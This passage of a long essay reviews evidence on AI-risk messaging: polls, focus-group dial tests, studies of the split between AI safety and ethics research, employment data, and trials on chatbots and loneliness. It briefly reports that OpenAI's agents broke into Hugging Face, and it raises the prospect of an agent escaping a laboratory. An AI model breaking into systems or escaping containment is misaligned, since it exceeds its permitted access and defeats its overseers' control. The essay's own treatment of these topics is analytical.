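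Ratings also don't require participants to choose between risks. A participant can give every risk a nine, but a foundation with $10 million has to choose what to fund, and a legislative committee with time for three hearings has to choose their subjects. Critics who complain of distraction are mostly complaining about choices like these. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of what happens when people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple kind of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

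Seeing a message repeatedly over years may have effects that reading it once does not. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and interviewed 57 people working in the field. They describe long contests between frames, such as AI as a passive tool and AI as a humanlike mind, and warn that it is hard to promote a nuanced position when people default to a frame they already have. They did not measure whether concern about one risk displaces concern about another, so their work is a reason to run longer experiments but not evidence that distraction happens.

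A better test would compare front pages, grant budgets and committee calendars before and after bursts of publicity, such as Coxon's resignation, over several years. If stories and hearings about benefits software became rarer after each burst, the critics would have a strong case, even if no reader's opinion had changed.

### Messages that move people

Even if extinction talk does no harm to other causes, humanist concerns could still be more persuasive than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They then tested which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

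Each respondent answered fifteen questions. In each one, they saw four of the messages, picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people often choose it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. Respondents had to choose between messages, whereas with ratings they could have called all of them compelling.

Messages about jobs did best. Those about children came second, and their scores varied least. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk had the lowest score overall. According to the abstract, existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six.

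Trippenbach and colleagues draw on psychology to explain the result, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things they can relate to themselves. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. Each theme had only three messages, so wording could also matter a good deal. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average score for the mental health theme. Without it, the average would have been about zero, meaning that people chose the theme's messages as best and worst almost equally often.

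The scores are also relative, so a message about extinction can rank last and still persuade some people. Nor does a top rank for a message about jobs mean that people will act on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and tended to think retraining was their own responsibility. A humanist campaign about work would therefore have to convince people both that the problem is real and that governments can do something about it.

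The researchers have a stake in the survey's result. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They believe extinction is a real danger and say early warnings moved them to act. Before the survey, Seismic had recommended talking about everyday harms. The team also wrote the messages it tested, though nothing suggests that they wanted extinction messages to fail.

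They aim to use concern about jobs and children to create public demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. This could make the two programmes complementary, but only if the rules address both sets of concerns. A law that keeps chatbots from forming romantic attachments with teenagers might be excellent but do nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping a laboratory.

Later focus groups tested connecting the two subjects in one argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a script as they listen. The most successful script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It went on to OpenAI's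 agents breaking into Hugging Face, then to future catastrophes, and ended with specific regulations.

In the July round, the script asked people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced that appeal with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of, and they then found catastrophe much more plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their survey nine months before the attack, so existential risk may have scored low partly because the subject was still abstract.

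The August script also dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber, because users did not think it applied to them. "AI is dehumanizing" did much better, particularly among liberals, though the difference was modest. Humanist vocabulary evidently works with an ordinary audience, but an argument about lost skills may need examples that listeners recognise in themselves or their children.

Engagious gives no participant numbers and names no sponsor in its summary. Focus groups are usually small, and members hear one another's opinions, so the method is better for finding out why an argument fails than for estimating how many people it would persuade. Engagious also changed several parts of the script between rounds and reports no group that heard about future harms before present ones. The sessions therefore suggest that moving from present harms to future ones can work, but they don't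 show that the order was the reason.

### Belief and priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a national poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of those issues.

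That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. Roughly 7% of voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with 5 or 6% of other voters. The figures are rounded, but they imply that voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

Saying these voters "don't care" is too harsh, because someone who cannot pay the rent may sensibly rank the cost of living above a danger she can do nothing about. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. For example, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

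Congressional staff had a similar impression of voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most in the November elections. Only 6% named AI or data centres, and 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

Questions that ask people to weigh AI against other problems undercount humanist concerns. A woman who fears that AI will take her job may answer "the economy", and a father worried about his daughter's attachment to a chatbot may answer "mental health". Someone worried about extinction by AI can only answer "AI". Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in a five-country survey in June 2025 ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

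Polls taken after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 produced much larger numbers. Eight days after he resigned, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

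The 27% and 73% figures come from different questions, so they don't show that belief in extinction rose over the summer. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone can truthfully answer that AI could end humanity, that they are very concerned about it, and that it is not likely. Respondents to a question about concern must also decide whether to report how bad the outcome would be or how much they worry about it given the odds.

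Repeated questions are better for measuring change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. That concern grew only among liberals counts against the hope that extinction will unite the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap on AI in general. In a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called its risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

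More Americans are concerned about ordinary harms from technology than about human extinction. In March, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy and 79% about its effect on children's development. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, so the figure for AI alone could be lower.

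Worry about work has also been growing. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, describe rising worry about job loss in a June Pew Research Center survey. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% two years before. If worry about extinction were crowding out worry about work, these numbers should have been falling. Their rise does not disprove crowding out, since more capable AI could raise both worries at once.

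The public seems to support AI regulation without having to choose between the framings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that respondents preferred slowing development to stopping it. Engagious reports that participants in its July sessions supported all six regulations it described, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

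Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent said humans and 33% said AI agents. Most of the public therefore sees the danger in the people who control the technology, as Leo and Müller and Spielkamp do. But the third of Americans who chose the agents are still a large minority, given that many critics used to call that possibility science fiction.

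Voters still wanted regulation in the autumn. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October in which most voters wanted new rules. Just before the elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters in a Bryson Gillette study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. It is easy to oppose something in a survey, though, and politicians will want to know how many of these people would change their vote over it. The Argument's poll suggests that in June very few would have.

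### Two research communities

Crowding out is more plausible among researchers than among newspaper readers, because someone who spends three years on one problem cannot spend those years on another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who works with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or one of 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

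Roytburg and Miller assigned each author with more than one paper to a camp based on those papers, then linked any two who had written a paper together. In 83.1% of the links, both authors belonged to the same camp. The camps are similar in size, so the figure would be around half if people chose co-authors at random.

Some of this pattern comes from the method. When two people write a paper on reward hacking, it counts towards a safety label for both of them, so co-authors tend to end up with the same label however broad their interests are. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling removes both this built-in resemblance and any real preference for similar co-authors, so the check cannot distinguish the two. Also, 51% of authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, so many researchers evidently use both vocabularies at some point.

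Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the camps fragile. Of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, 88.1% passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. But the figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration is what we should expect in any field where a few people write many papers. Their stronger evidence of distance is that only 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps were within five co-author steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

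People who never write together may still read and answer one another, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how researchers in AI ethics and AI safety discuss each other's field in their papers. (Kasirzadeh, whose theory of accumulative risk joins the two subjects, also works at Google DeepMind.) They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including work that had not been peer reviewed.

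A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count 3 or 4 as high, which produces four modes:

- **Disengagement** (low on both): the paper ignores the other field or mentions it only in passing.
- **Radical confrontation** (high engagement, low integration): the paper takes on the other field's ideas in order to reject them.
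- **Compartmentalized coexistence** (low engagement, high integration): the paper places both sets of concerns side by side without examining the disagreement.
- **Critical bridging** (high on both): the paper faces the disagreement and also builds something that serves both fields.

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers. Of the rest, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of those 32, and some of them argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does. Safety researchers mention ethics research more often than ethics researchers mention safety research, but usually only in passing.

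Open hostility is rare in formal research, appearing in under 1% of papers. It may be more common on social media and in the online forums where many safety researchers argue, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study.

The 95.4% figure is harder to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but we cannot identify a refusal from their scores. A paper on measuring bias in mortgage decisions gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions AI safety, even though there was probably no reason to mention it. Most papers in most fields ignore neighboring fields. To know whether this figure is unusual, we would need the same measurement for a comparable pair of fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

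The classification is also approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They got 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The later agreement is not independent, because the model's reasons had influenced their scores. Errors of this size could easily change the count of 32, but they are unlikely to turn the large majority into a minority.

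### Separation and competition

Neither study shows that safety research takes anything from ethics research. How often two groups write papers together doesn't show whether they compete. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists seldom do, yet both can prosper unless they share a fixed budget, while regular co-authors may apply for the same job. To find competition, someone would have to examine where grants, posts and students would otherwise have gone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that funding and lobbying may be the main causes of confrontation and that they did not study either.

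Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of papers matching only safety terms and papers matching only ethics terms, which hints that safety has not crowded out ethics at these conferences. But their count included two conferences devoted to ethics, which helps to balance the totals. Not all safety research is about extinction, either. Much of the safety work that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected deals with technical faults, such as a system failing on unfamiliar data, which a hospital would want to fix whatever it thought about superintelligence.

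Separation can hold both fields back even when they don't compete, because each has methods the other could use. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the techniques safety researchers developed for examining the inside of a model could help ethics researchers audit it for bias. Ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help decide what values a system should follow. The fields already meet most often on this question of values. About a third of the papers that engage closely with the other field deal with moral reasoning or with training systems on human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers.

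The two fields overlap very little on engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers. This matters because one field's safeguard can cause a problem that concerns the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have made models biased against marginalised groups. A developer could use such a method, record fewer abusive outputs and count it as a success, but would miss the new bias unless someone tested the same model for that too.

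## What employment records and workplace studies show

The US economy has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had stayed on its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this figure from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs employers would have added on the old trend, so more than half of the total depends on whether that trend was a reasonable guide. According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

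The report's researchers think employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying more off. Kaymak (2026) found the same in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed commentary. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but are not losing jobs any faster.

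*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Several business leaders had expected one. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

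### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could automate the occupation's tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, unlike construction.

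Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if they had kept pace with the other groups. Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs.

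Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, so whatever hurt young workers' employment in those occupations did not do so at every age. Total employment across all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no evidence of widespread job loss from AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change among them has little effect on the total.

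Earlier versions of the study reported a gap of 13% and then 16%, which makes the growth look faster than it was because those estimates adjusted for changes at each firm. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months. Fortune (2026) put the pace at about half a point a month, somewhat faster than these figures imply.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Dallas Fed study, found a similar pattern, with fewer people moving straight into exposed occupations from outside the workforce.

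Employment also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic estimates how often people use Claude to do a task for them and how often they use it to help them do the task themselves. In occupations one standard deviation higher on the first kind of use, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about ten percentage points lower. Occupations where the second kind was common showed no such drop, and employment of people in their forties was slightly higher there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces textbook knowledge than knowledge gained through practice. If so, employers may be cutting the jobs in which people used to get that practice.

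### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, think the decline in jobs exposed to AI began too early for AI to be the main cause. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) summarises their argument. The decline began months before ChatGPT's release, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points from March 2022 to the summer of 2023. Expensive borrowing discourages hiring, which affects people looking for their first job soonest. Google might prefer this explanation because it sells AI, but that doesn't make the dates wrong.

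Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. The data come from firms with records going back to 2018, and the ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap, percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
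|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Rate-sensitive occupations such as construction tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the comparison group more. But the measure of rate sensitivity is weak for office work, because it predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

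Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the fall. By mid-2020, exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–2019. They have since lost about 30 points, which erased that gain and left them about 17 points below their 2018–2019 relative position. Technology companies did much of the hiring that later looked excessive, but excluding them, or all computer occupations, changes the result little.

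Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the range includes zero. AI may reduce employment specifically in jobs that need degrees, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or some other problem in the graduate job market, would produce the same pattern. Because either explanation could be right, Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat −18 and −9 as the ends of a range.

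The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points at the ADP firms and about 2 points in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed most on education, health and public administration. Applying the 19% figure to every young American in an exposed job would therefore be a mistake.

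A general hiring slowdown has surely contributed. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which people with jobs keep them and newcomers struggle to get in. In *Aggregate or Structural*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) estimate that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall in the rate at which unemployed people have found jobs since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one, and that seems fair given the American evidence.

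### Denmark's still waters

Exposure is only a guess about which jobs AI could affect. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured actual use by surveying about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. The researchers linked the survey answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

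Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar workers who did not, by 9% if their employer encouraged use and 4% if not. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay changed in each group after November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. They found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

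These results are compatible with the American ones for several reasons. An established accountant's pay can stay the same while her firm stops recruiting trainees, and the American payroll study also found little change in base pay. The Danish records end eighteen months earlier, before most companies had agents that could do long tasks on their own. An average across all workers also doesn't show what happens to the youngest.

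The studies conflict over why early-career employment has declined. Denmark has had a similar decline, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Even if each of these workplaces, about 43% of the total, had reduced its share of young workers by a third of a percentage point, the most the estimates allow, the overall share would have fallen by only 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points. It fell by about 0.6 points, from around 8%. Chatbot adoption could therefore explain at most a quarter of the Danish decline up to 2024.

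AI could still have caused more of the decline in hiring if firms stopped recruiting because they expected to need fewer people, whether or not they had adopted chatbots. The Danish comparison would miss this effect, since employers with and without chatbots would both have cut back. Interest rates or a weak economy would produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, somebody would need to repeat the Danish study with records from 2026.

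Researchers also disagree about pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found slower real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, mostly among the lowest earners, and no effect on employment. This is nearly the reverse of what the payroll study found. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, and used data from whole occupations, which cannot separate young workers from their managers. But the payroll study measured base salaries, which leave out bonuses, overtime and tips, so it could have missed some loss of pay.

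### What happens to the work itself

Humanist critics care about the work people do as well as whether they have a job. Humlum and Vestergaard found more change in workers' tasks than in their pay. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted chatbots said AI had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. Some of these tasks were creative, such as drafting and developing ideas. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot still reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

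About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. Humanists International hopes AI will give people more leisure, but evidently a fast tool won't do that unless someone decides that workers can keep the time it saves.

Chatbots also have benefits. Danish users whose employers encouraged chatbots reported more creativity and job satisfaction than other users. The few who changed occupation increased their earnings 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes, usually by moving into better-paid work where chatbots were more relevant. They might have done well without chatbots, but the pattern fits the hope that AI can give people access to expertise they lack.

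*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is the best-known field study of AI assistance at work. It covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which allowed the researchers to compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant, which suggested replies during live chats, increased the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least experienced agents gained most, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Customers also became more polite, which matters in a job that involves dealing with angry people.

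The agents in the study already had jobs, so this finding doesn't contradict employers hiring fewer beginners. A tool that makes a beginner productive in two months gives a company a reason to hire beginners, but it also lets the company handle the same number of complaints with fewer people. Which effect is stronger depends on how much more customer support people want when it becomes cheaper, and on whether the next version of the tool needs a human agent.

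AI is also changing how employers supervise people through algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. For *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers, but no workers, in six countries. It found at least one such tool at 90% of American firms, 79% of firms in the four European countries and 40% of Japanese firms. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had some concern, including that it was unclear who was accountable. Leo makes the same complaint about algorithms in public life.

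Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples, covering 23,461 people, in a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but they found that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored them openly and less intrusively. Most of this research came before today's AI, which can read every message instead of counting keystrokes, so the stress could now be worse.

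Supervision by software does not always reduce autonomy, though. *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (Wood et al., 2019) draws on interviews with 107 people in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who did online jobs through platforms, and on a survey of 679. The platforms rated and ranked workers by algorithm but seldom told them how or when to work, so many had flexible, varied and complex jobs. The same system left some isolated, badly paid and short of sleep, because they had to keep winning the next job. Humanist critics would have to weigh the freedom to choose one's hours against this exhaustion.

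### The people who label the data

Companies also need people to label training examples and remove disturbing material. Hara and colleagues (2018) used software to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs that many AI researchers used to label data. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, partly because workers spent unpaid time looking for tasks. Only 4% earned more than the US minimum wage of $7.25. These figures are old, and specialists who now train models in law or medicine can earn far more.

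Some of the work also causes psychological harm. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI. All four of the workers it interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. Four interviews are too few to show how common such injuries are, but they are enough to show that someone should have been checking for them.

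The Kenyan workers' labels trained a filter that helped keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers, but labelling it harmed the workers. The company could have kept the filter and still paid for counselling, limited how much anyone had to read in a day, and raised wages. In this case, meeting the humanist demand would have affected the company's budget more than safety.

### What payslips leave out

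None of these records measure dignity. Payroll data would not distinguish between two warehouse workers who earn the same wage for the same hours, even if one plans her own route and the other gets a warning whenever she pauses for too long. By Tasioulas's standard, only the first has much meaningful work. Satisfaction surveys help, but people get used to bad jobs, and some people complain often about excellent ones. An inspector enforcing dignity at work would have to check things such as whether workers can challenge a rating, whether someone with authority hears the challenge, and how often the rating changes as a result.

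Employment records do give governments a reason to act before mass layoffs. If employers have stopped hiring beginners, payments to people who lose their jobs will not reach those who never got one. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, has proposed putting full employment ahead of cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Leo would probably approve of this proposal. The case for creating these jobs is the same whether AI or interest rates caused most of the decline, though a government would expect to need them for longer if AI did.

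Past data are a poor guide to near-total automation. So far, growth in less exposed occupations has offset most of the lost jobs for young Americans, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only 1.9%. Other occupations can offset the losses only while there are jobs AI cannot do. The usual method of measurement would also fail, because it compares exposed workers with less exposed ones, as the 19% figure does. If AI could replace both groups, the gap between them could shrink to nothing while nearly everyone lost their job.

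## What trials and usage records show about relationships, skill and judgement

Humanist critics also worry about harms other than lost pay, including harms to relationships, judgement and skill. They expect that people who confide in chatbots will see less of their friends, that people who are always told they are right will stop apologising, and that people who let a machine do a task will forget how to do it. Researchers have tested all of these fears, partly in randomised trials. These trials assign people to treatments by chance, so the groups are alike on average at the start and a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment.

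### Loneliness and company

In the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

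People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, with the heaviest user at nearly 28. A man whose wife had just left him might both use the chatbot more and grow lonelier because of the separation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions the team registered in advance, which were about voices and topics rather than the amount of use.

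The randomised comparisons found tiny, mixed effects. People who talked to the chatbot ended the month slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and a little less dependent on it. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic. Even these figures are imperfect, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which was itself affected by the type of chatbot. People spent over six minutes a day with the expressive voice and about four typing.

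The trial's main weakness is that everyone in it used a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising, but with no chatbot-free group for comparison, we can't tell whether AI or the time of year caused these changes.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and detected ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

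Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (by 0.10). Two weeks after the trial, when everybody could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

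Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the small requests for help that keep people in touch, such as asking your mother for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. What participants wrote afterwards gives this some support. About 8% of the two-week group said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI, although 42% had noticed little or no change in their social lives.

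The result is fragile. Participants knew which group they were in and could guess what the researchers expected. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the others. The one-day group could earn a bonus of only $5.71, while the others could earn $80. If sociable people in the one-day group were the most likely to drop out, those who remained would look lonelier than the full group was. The researchers got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout, but they had designed the trial to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found. Giving up AI had no measurable effect on mood or general well-being.

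Surveys cover far more people but are less conclusive. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

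Lonely teenagers may be more likely to try AI companions, so users could be lonelier than non-users even if companions had no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones try a companion, compared with a quarter of the rest. Of the 300 users, 100 (33%) are lonely, and of the 700 non-users, 100 (14%) are lonely. Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, although companions caused none of the loneliness. Something else, such as moving to a new town, might also cause both loneliness and companion use. Gallup's researchers say they can't distinguish these explanations. They did find that having no trusted adult outside the family was associated with having no strong friendships of any kind, which suggests that a lonely teenager's problem may have started well before they used a chatbot.

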